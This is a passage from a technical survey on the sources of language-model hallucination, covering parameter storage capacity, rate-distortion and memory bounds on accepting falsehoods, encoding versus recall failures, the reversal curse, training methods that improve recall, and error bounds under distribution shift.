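A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 10,000 words and on no others. There are infinitely many such questions, but if they make up only one in a billion of the questions people ask, the error rate is one in a billion. Suzuki and He (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough training data of high enough quality can make the probability of hallucination negligible, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. Kalai and Vempala argue that most language models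 give every possible string some probability, so these models will all state a falsehood eventually, and only the rate is worth measuring.

For arbitrary facts, however, "sufficient" data can be an impractical amount, such as the nine-million-fold increase in the Zipf example.

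## How much can a model of fixed size and design get right?

Even if the training text contained every fact that anyone might ask about, a model would have to store those facts in a fixed number of parameters. If they do not all fit, some answers will be wrong however much text the model is trained on. This capacity limit depends on how many bits of information one parameter can hold.

### Bits per parameter

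Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, then used sentence templates to turn these into short English biographies. Because these values were random, the researchers could calculate that there were 47.6 bits to learn about each person, plus the information in the name.

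They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million of these people. They calculated how much a model had stored from its loss on the names and values, ignoring the filler words. A birth date in this data has 67,200 possible values, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. If a trained model gives the true date a probability of 1/4, it is missing 2 of those bits and has stored 14.

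When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With only 100 appearances, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings of tokens instead of text. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They compared the total entropy of the strings with their length when compressed by a trained model, and counted the difference as memorised. As they added strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters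 memorised at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Much of the gap probably comes from the different tasks in the two experiments. A model trained on the biographies has to learn English sentences and connect each name with its facts in many wordings, while a model trained on random strings only has to reproduce them. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Each run processed about 2 billion examples, so a model learning 36,000 strings saw each one more than 50,000 times. Neither study tested how much each difference matters. Because training may miss the best setting of the parameters, Morris and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models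 from the facts they can recall, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

The number of bits a parameter can hold is much better established than the number of bits in human knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes over the data, to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database.

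Junk in real training text also wastes capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced that factor to two. The token added no parameters, so most of the shortfall came from how training had allocated the models' capacity.

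### What too little storage does to answers

A model that cannot store every fact exactly can store them approximately. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, gives the least storage needed for a chosen error rate. For facts with K equally likely values, of which the model may get a share D wrong, the cost per fact in bits is

$$R(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1), \qquad h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

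for any D up to 1 − 1/K, the error rate of pure guessing.

The formula comes from counting possible lists. A list of M facts has K^M possible versions, so storing the right one exactly takes M log₂ K bits. If a share D of the entries may be wrong, one stored list is accurate enough for every true list that differs from it in DM places. Specifying those places would take about M × h(D) bits, and specifying the wrong values in them would take DM × log₂(K − 1) bits. Allowing the errors reduces the number of bits the model needs by the sum of these two amounts.

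A birthday has 365 possible values, so storing one exactly takes about 8.5 bits. With half that budget, a model that always answers has an error rate of at least 39%. At that rate, the required storage is 8.51 − 0.96 − 3.29 = 4.26 bits per birthday, where 0.96 bits is the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong and 3.29 bits is the average remaining uncertainty about the correct date. The table compares always answering with storing some birthdays exactly and abstaining on the rest.

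| Storage per birthday | Wrong answers if the model always answers | Abstentions if it stores only some birthdays, exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 6.4 bits | 17% | 25% |
| 4.3 bits | 39% | 50% |
| 2.1 bits | 64% | 75% |

With half the budget, approximate storage gives 61% right answers and 39% wrong ones, while exact storage gives 50% right answers and no wrong ones. The approximate version cannot abstain on only its least certain answers, because in the best code every answer is equally uncertain. It scores higher if only right answers count, but exact storage scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.3 points. The size of the memory limits how many birthdays a model can get right, but the objective determines how many of the rest it gets wrong instead of abstaining.

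### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine this limit with the problem of missing facts. Suppose there are N equally likely questions, each with one of K answers chosen at random. The model sees M of the answers in training, has B bits in which to store them, and must answer every question. Let δ(r) be the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, which comes from solving the formula above for D. Then

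$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\frac{M}{N}\,\delta\!\left(\frac{B}{M}\right)}_{\text{seen, but stored too coarsely}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)}_{\text{never seen}}$$

The second term plays the same role as the missing mass. The model has no information about those answers, so it guesses correctly once in K tries on average. The first term holds because a memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers, and later computation cannot add more.

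Suppose a model has to learn the birthdays of 1,000 people, but its training text gives only 800 of them and it has half the storage it needs for those 800. Storing the birthdays coarsely adds 31 percentage points of error and the missing birthdays add 20, for a total error rate of 51%. Doubling the storage removes the 31 points. If the text instead supplies the other 200 birthdays but the storage stays the same, the total falls only to 48%, and the error rate on the original 800 rises from 39% to 48% because more facts share the same space.

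The model in this example spreads its memory evenly. A model could instead ignore new facts once its memory is full, so limited storage does not by itself make extra data harmful. The bound is optimistic in that it leaves out the memory needed to store which birthday belongs to which person. It is too pessimistic about facts that follow from one another, because the model can then use a single stored fact to answer several questions.

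To test the theory, Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to match invented names with random digits. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A higher rank means more added parameters. The table shows the error rate on facts the model was taught. Guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

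| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Errors rise with the number of facts and fall with the number of added parameters, as the theory predicts. In another test, the error rate on 8,192 questions was 45% when every answer was independent but 9% when each underlying fact determined about ten answers.

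But the added parameters were probably not full. Going by the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, even rank 4 adds about 3 million parameters. The largest set of facts contains only 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per added parameter, far below the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Each fact also appeared just 20 times in training, in two wordings. Interference between facts or too little training could therefore explain the errors as well as a lack of room. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a stand-in for memory.

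### Why a limited memory accepts falsehoods

To abstain on facts it has not stored, a model must recognise the ones it has, and recognition also takes memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much. They imagine a huge set of plausible claims, of which a tiny, randomly chosen fraction are true. The model sees every true claim in training and gives every claim in the set a confidence score between 0 and 1.

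A model with no memory of the facts would give true and false claims the same distribution of scores. Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory needed per fact, in bits, is the KL divergence from the distribution of scores on true claims to the distribution on false ones. A model that accepts every true claim and a fraction q of the false ones therefore needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

Suppose a system stores a 10-bit code for each fact instead of the fact itself, and accepts any claim whose code matches. It never rejects a true claim, but a false claim matches by chance once in 1,024 times, so about a thousand of every million plausible false claims will pass. Each extra bit halves that number.

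The best-known part of Guo and Li's result concerns a model trained with logarithmic loss, the same kind of penalty that next-token training uses. They prove that for a given amount of memory, only one pattern of confidence scores is optimal. The model gives every true claim the same high confidence and most false claims zero confidence, but it gives the remaining false claims the same confidence as the true ones, so no threshold can separate them.

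Whether this is a capacity limit or a product of the loss depends on which part of the result one means. The trade-off between memory and errors is a capacity limit, because the theorem covers almost any way of scoring errors. Xu and colleagues give a convenient version of it. If a model has b bits per fact and accepts a share α of the true claims, then

$$\text{share of false claims accepted} \;\ge\; 2^{-(b+h(\alpha))/\alpha}$$

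With 4 bits per fact, the limits are as follows.

| True claims accepted | False claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 28 trillion |

A model with little memory can avoid nearly all falsehoods by forgetting most facts, but logarithmic loss never favours that trade. Changing the weight this loss puts on false claims changes the confidence the model assigns equally to facts and to the falsehoods it accepts. With the same amount of memory, it still accepts the same fraction of falsehoods. Remembering every fact and confidently accepting some falsehoods is therefore a result of the loss, and a penalty on yes-or-no decisions could favour forgetting instead.

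The theorem's assumptions also limit what it implies for chatbots. It describes a model trained on claims labelled true or false, but pretraining data has no such labels. It assumes that the facts have no pattern and that training finds the optimum. The trade-off applies more widely, because any rule for when to answer or abstain sorts claims into accepted and rejected ones.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, which learned to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings of that length. As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as true ones, and the spread of scores came within about 12% of the theoretical optimum. In a second experiment, they used LoRA to teach 10,000 ID or book numbers to a model with 2 billion parameters. Those runs came within 14% to 22% of the optimum for their error rates, but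 the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter.

Only the memory that training devotes to arbitrary facts matters here, and it can be much smaller than the whole network. Xu and colleagues show that learning general rules uses part of the same limited capacity. Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on invented profiles, in which a model with 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. For the rest, it wrote fluent but false profiles.

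### How recall grows with size

Capacity is harder to measure in real models because they do not come with a known list of facts. Smith and colleagues measured recall instead in their test of scholarly references. They scored each of the 38 models' 8,913 references from 0 to 1 by multiplying a mark for how well its details matched a real publication by a mark for relevance to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the automatic checking service, but its ratings matched 94% of human ratings, and it certified no invented references in that comparison.

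For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, a rough measure of the topic's share of the training text. By these coefficients, multiplying P by ten helps as much as multiplying S by about 1,600. The formula explains 60% of the variation across all 16 models and between 74% and 94% within single families, though each family has only three to six models.

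Smith and colleagues suggest that facts share overlapping directions inside a network and interfere with one another. In their explanation, larger networks have less interference, and frequent facts leave a stronger signal. The curve fits this explanation but does not prove it. Citation counts offer some support, since Llama 3.1 405B could recall less famous work than Llama 3.1 8B. The references they recalled correctly had a median of 806 and 2,419 citations, respectively.

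DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall score. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with at most 405 billion parameters.

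The difference between those two topics is also larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall results would suggest. Across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with the number of publications (0.02), whereas the median correlation for all 38 models was 0.55. The score of 0.43 is based on at most ten references, and a topic with only 32 works has few relevant ones to list.

Models of the same size can differ widely in how much they get right. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 with its reasoning mode off. Differences in training data or method must account for most of that gap. A low score also doesn't show whether the model never stored a reference or stored it but failed to recall it.

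### Errors built into the design

Some errors remain even when a model has ample storage, because its design cannot represent the right rule. The trigram model, which cannot tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", is the standard example. Kalai and colleagues derive its error rate from their link between writing valid text and judging it. A judge that uses trigram probabilities must give "her mind" the same verdict whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it is wrong half the time. With two possible answers, their theorem for multiple-choice questions then gives

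$$\text{error} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\times\tfrac{1}{2} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Considering the two sentences directly gives the same error rate. A transformer can use any word in its context, so switching to one eliminates this error.

Counting letters is a less clear-cut case. Kalai and colleagues use false statements such as "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" to illustrate errors caused by a poor representation. The model receives only each token's number in the vocabulary, which does not show how the token is spelled. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which the model receives in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten attempts, it returned 2 or 3.

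The model has enough parameters to store the spelling of every token. Spelling out 100,000 tokens of five letters each takes at most 2.4 million bits, which would fit in little more than a million parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base network, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D. It had the same number of parameters and read the same tokens, but further training had taught it to write out intermediate steps. For short words, then, the error depends on the model's procedure as well as on how the text is represented, and a different training objective can remove much of it.

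### What scale, tools and retrieval remove

A model's storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to its parameter count, so scale can remove errors that come from coarse storage. But parameters store rare facts inefficiently. At 1 to 2 bits per parameter, the birthdays of 100 million people would take 425 to 850 million parameters, not counting the names, and the training text would have to repeat each birthday a hundred times or more. A database could hold the same dates in about 106 megabytes, with each one entered only once.

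In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents in such a database and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer there. The model then doesn't have to store the fact, and Guo and Li point out that their limit no longer restricts it. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend retrieval for topics too rare for a model to recall. Tools can similarly carry out some procedures for the model. A one-line program counts letters exactly, however the tokenizer splits the word, provided the model runs it and copies the word correctly.

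A model that uses retrieval does not have to store the facts it looks up, but it must find the right document and use it correctly. Wang and colleagues put growing numbers of facts into the prompts of large models and asked about one near the middle, using different wording from the original. Errors increased with the number of facts, even though the prompt always contained the answer. Search also cannot find facts that nobody has published. As Kalai and colleagues note, some birthdays are unlisted, so even a model with perfect search would need to abstain on them.

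## Do models lack rare facts or fail to recall them?

A model can get a fact wrong even though its parameters contain it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives an example about Oasis. A model may correctly answer that the band first performed at the Boardwalk club, but name the wrong band when asked who played their first concert there. The second answer is a recall failure, meaning a wrong answer about a fact that the model can reproduce in another context. An ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish recall failures from missing knowledge.

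### The WikiProfile study

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each fact. Each fact connects two things in the order the article mentions them. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band first and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, later.

| Type | Number | Example |
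|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the article from just before Paterson's name, or answer a question about him after reading the same passage |
| Direct recall | 2 | Name the bassist who helped to form Love and Money (two wordings) |
| Reverse recall | 2 | Name the band that Paterson helped to form (two wordings) |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions again, with four options each |

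Every model answered each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A question's grade g is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, ignoring partly correct and irrelevant answers. If e₁ and e₂ are the encoding tasks and q₁ to q₄ the recall questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded:}\;\; \max\{g(e_1),g(e_2)\} > \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\;\; \min\{g(q_1),\dots,g(q_4)\} > \tfrac12$$

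A fact therefore counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding task, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers measured encoding with extended reasoning off, and recall both with and without it.

| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
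| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 34% and 26%. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and fewer than 20% of those not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall stored facts.

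As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, its encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 58% of the failures that remained. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. In their data, however, recall did improve with size. Without reasoning, the smallest Gemma model recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47%. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

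Rare facts were harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. Reasoning narrowed this recall gap from 21 to 12.5 percentage points.

### How much depends on the definitions?

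Passing at least one task out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time and all four recall questions 66% of the time. About 34% of the facts would then count as encoded but not known, the same share as for GPT-5, even though all the questions were equally hard.

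Real results for the same fact are not independent, and chance alone would not make reverse questions harder than direct ones. But the strict rule enlarges the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four recall questions for about 65%. Asking only direct questions would therefore reveal about half as many recall failures.

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether several other choices affected their results. When they raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and reasoning still recovered more than 10% of all facts. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. They found no significant difference between formal and natural wordings in 104 comparisons. Reverse questions also remained harder when the researchers included facts that were not encoded,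 and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks support the general pattern, but they all use one task for encoding and four for recall.

The study's use of Wikipedia also makes it more likely that models have encoded the facts. Developers usually include Wikipedia in their training text, and other websites copy it. A fact on a rarely viewed page may therefore appear many times in training, so "rare" in this study does not mean mentioned only once. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sources.

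The passages in the encoding tasks, which average 116 words, might also help a model infer an answer it has not stored. The researchers therefore removed facts that seemed guessable from the passage. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a small model can rarely infer the answer from the passage. A larger model could still infer more from the same passages, so some of its apparent advantage in encoding may come from better guessing. Running the same tasks on events that happened after the models' training ended would show how much of the advantage comes from guessing.

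### Answers that models recognise but do not produce

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The share was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models, so it did not shrink in the largest ones.

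Supplying the first token of an answer also gives a hint, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To separate hints from stored knowledge, Sok and colleagues gave four models two possible starts for each question, one correct and one wrong. The wrong start came from another question with the same type of answer, and the model had assigned the two starts about equal probability. The models continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a model recognises the correct start on some questions and favours either one at random on the rest, it recognises the correct start on 20% to 33% of questions. The hint probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement.

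Researchers can also test for knowledge using a model's internal activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to a question, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier that read its activations. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers call this difference hidden knowledge.

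On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. In these cases, the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list. They had also trained the classifier on about 2,000 other questions about the same kinds of facts, such as authors and spouses. The classifier may therefore have used some general signs of a plausible answer as well as what the model had stored about a particular person.

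### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Recalling a bassist's name takes no chain of deductions, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons, the first of which is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, was then 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. Repeating the sentence beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

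The second reason is that related facts can lead the model to the answer. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. The researchers then took the facts from its earlier reasoning, which listed the other kings, and removed the statement that gave the answer. When they gave the model the remaining facts, it answered correctly. Such facts mattered most when the model had many attempts, because they let it reach answers that it otherwise almost never produced.

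A model can also recall false information while reasoning, which can lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

Training determines how well a model uses this extra computation. In WikiProfile, instructing the Gemma models to reason step by step made them more likely to find a correct answer at least once in eight attempts, but less consistent. Models trained specifically to reason improved on both measures. Even these models may not reason in the best way for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that adding an instruction to think step by step raised their recall by 0.8%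 on average.

### How training can cause recall failures

Lukas Berglund and colleagues first described the "reversal curse", in which a model learns a fact in one direction but cannot answer the reverse question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a fair test needs a valid inverse question, which swapping the words does not always produce. For example, "a poodle is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a poodle.

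The next-token loss helps to explain the problem. Suppose every training sentence names a band A before its bassist B. Ignoring the other words, the loss on the sentence is −ln q(A) − ln q(B|A), which does not directly train the model to predict A from B. Bayes' rule does give the reverse probability:

$$q(A\mid B) = \frac{q(A)\,q(B\mid A)}{\sum_{A'} q(A')\,q(B\mid A')}$$

To use this rule, however, the model would have to compute how strongly every possible band A′ predicts the bassist. The model contains the information it needs, but next-token prediction on these sentences doesn't train it to do that search.

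This also suggests another interpretation of a WikiProfile result. When given four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had learned the connection in both directions. But the prompt lists four bands, so a model can answer using only the forward connection, by checking which band predicts Paterson.

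Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence for this reading. Training a model to restore hidden words improved reverse recall, but only when the model had to predict the first-named entity. Internally, the model appeared to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one shared fact. Errors that this method removes without new data or parameters are training-induced, although storing a second entry may use more of the model's capacity. Changing the data can also help. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with regularisation added to the training data, and describes earlier attempts that reordered or paraphrased the training examples.

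Later training can also damage recall. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning made it hallucinate more about facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. The model's accuracy on other known facts reached 93% early in training, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, its accuracy finished at 96%.

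They then trained the same network on the same facts, but added a penalty to the loss when its predictions moved away from those of a copy saved early in training. The decline shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the network forgot facts because it had run out of capacity. Teaching it a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, while teaching it facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused much more, so the main cause was interference between similar names. But a wrong answer after fine-tuning does not show whether the old fact is gone or only harder to recall.

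### Training that improves recall

Reinforcement learning can make stored answers easier to produce. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three open models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by a relative average of about 27%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers left it at 29%.

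The original models could usually produce the same correct answers within 256 attempts, so the rewards had mostly made existing answers more likely. Part of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer a benchmark expects, but probably not all of it, because training on one set of questions also helped on others.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts absent from a large collection of web text, then tested it on different kinds of facts that were common in that text but that the model had failed to produce in three attempts. Its accuracy on these rose from zero to 10.1%, compared with 1.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from repeatedly training the model on its own latest correct answers.

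Another approach is to change how the training text presents the facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes ways to study each document, such as linking its facts to others or testing itself, and then uses them to write new training text. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on text generated this way from the source Wikipedia articles for 3,449 difficult questions.

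| Training on the articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the original text | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 66% |

Active Reading needed about 4 billion generated words, or more than half a million per article. Recall fell when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, but a higher learning rate and more ordinary pretraining text restored it. Gains like these do not always carry over to a full training run. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that several kinds of augmentation helped in small experiments but made no significant difference when combined or used at a larger scale. After the developers extended augmentation to many more factual web pages, it became one of the two largest sources of improvement on factual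 questions in the final model.

### Which rare-fact errors are floors?

Rewards can only strengthen a correct answer that the model sometimes produces. When Yang and colleagues used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, its SimpleQA score did not improve, going from 5.4% to 4.7%. Yet Active Reading raised a model of the same size to 66% on the SimpleQA questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Most of that model's original errors on those questions were therefore not due to limited capacity or to simple recall failures that rewards could repair. The facts were probably in its pretraining data, but it had not learned them in a form it could use.

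The minimum error rate is unchanged for facts that the training text never states. The singleton theorem concerns these facts, and a model without a search tool can only guess them or abstain. WikiProfile cannot measure how common such facts are, because all its facts come from Wikipedia. Even the 4% of facts that GPT-5 neither encoded nor knew were probably in its training text, so another way of training might have taught it some of them.

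Better recall could also change forecasts based on model size. A model is estimated to need about 50 trillion parameters to list references reliably on a very rare topic, assuming recall keeps improving with size as it did in the models tested.

We know least about the facts between these two groups, which the training text states only once or a few times. The experiments that measured storage capacity with invented biographies repeated each fact at least 100 times, and Active Reading rewrites each article at great length, so neither shows whether a model stores a fact after a single mention. To find out, researchers would need to count how often an open model's training text mentions each fact, and test encoding and recall of that fact separately.

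## What happens when the questions differ from the training data?

Most experiments on storage and recall test models on facts from their training text. In use, models also receive inputs that differ from that text. This difference is called distribution shift.

Sometimes the task is unfamiliar. Few people write in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, so a model has seen little of it in training. The rules of the language still determine whether the model's program works.

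In other cases the question is familiar but the answer has changed. Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026, so a model trained on earlier text may still say she is the mayor.

A model can also cause a shift through its own output. In pretraining, it predicts each token from text that someone else wrote, but in use it predicts from text that includes its own earlier tokens. After a mistake, that text may look unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

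### A bound on the error after a shift

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved a general bound on how much a shift can raise a predictor's error rate. Call the training distribution the source S and the questions met in use the target T. In the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives, any predictor h in a chosen family satisfies

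$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d(S,T) \;+\; \lambda$$

Here ε is an error rate, and λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor in the family can reach. The middle term, ½d, measures how much the source and target inputs differ. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of predictors in the family, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

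To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target question, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

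Suppose a model must decode messages in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In the training text, 99% of the messages use a shift of 13 and 1% use a shift of 12, but users send equal numbers of both. A model that decodes only the shift of 13 has a source error of 1% and a target error of 50%. One rule covers both shifts, so λ is zero if the family can represent that rule. Two predictors that differ only on the shift of 12 disagree on 1% of source messages and 50% of target messages, so ½d is 49 points. With λ at zero, the bound is 1% plus 49 points, or 50%, which equals the model's target error.

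More text in the same proportions can lower only the source error. A more even mixture also lowers the middle term. However, the bound can be far above the actual error, because it would still be 49% for a model that had learned both shifts perfectly.

Suppose users ask who the mayor of a city is, and 10% of cities have changed mayor since training. The questions are the same as before, so the middle term is zero. But a predictor that gives one answer per city must be wrong about each changed city either before or after the change, so λ is 10%. A model with a source error of 2% has a target error of at most 12%, and at least 8% because the two errors must add up to at least λ. Training on more old text would only bring the model closer to being wrong about exactly the 10% of cities that have changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's conclusion that when λ is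 large, there is no hope of getting a good target predictor by training on the source alone.

This floor depends on what the question contains. If every question includes the date, one predictor can name the old mayor for earlier dates and the new mayor for later ones, so λ falls to zero. But every question with a new date is then an unfamiliar input, and the middle term can rise to 100% because the date doesn't supply the new mayor's name.

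Nobody can calculate these terms for a large language model. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that even estimating the divergence is hard, because it requires a search over all pairs of predictors. Researchers therefore measure the effects of a shift directly.

### Unfamiliar tasks and improbable answers

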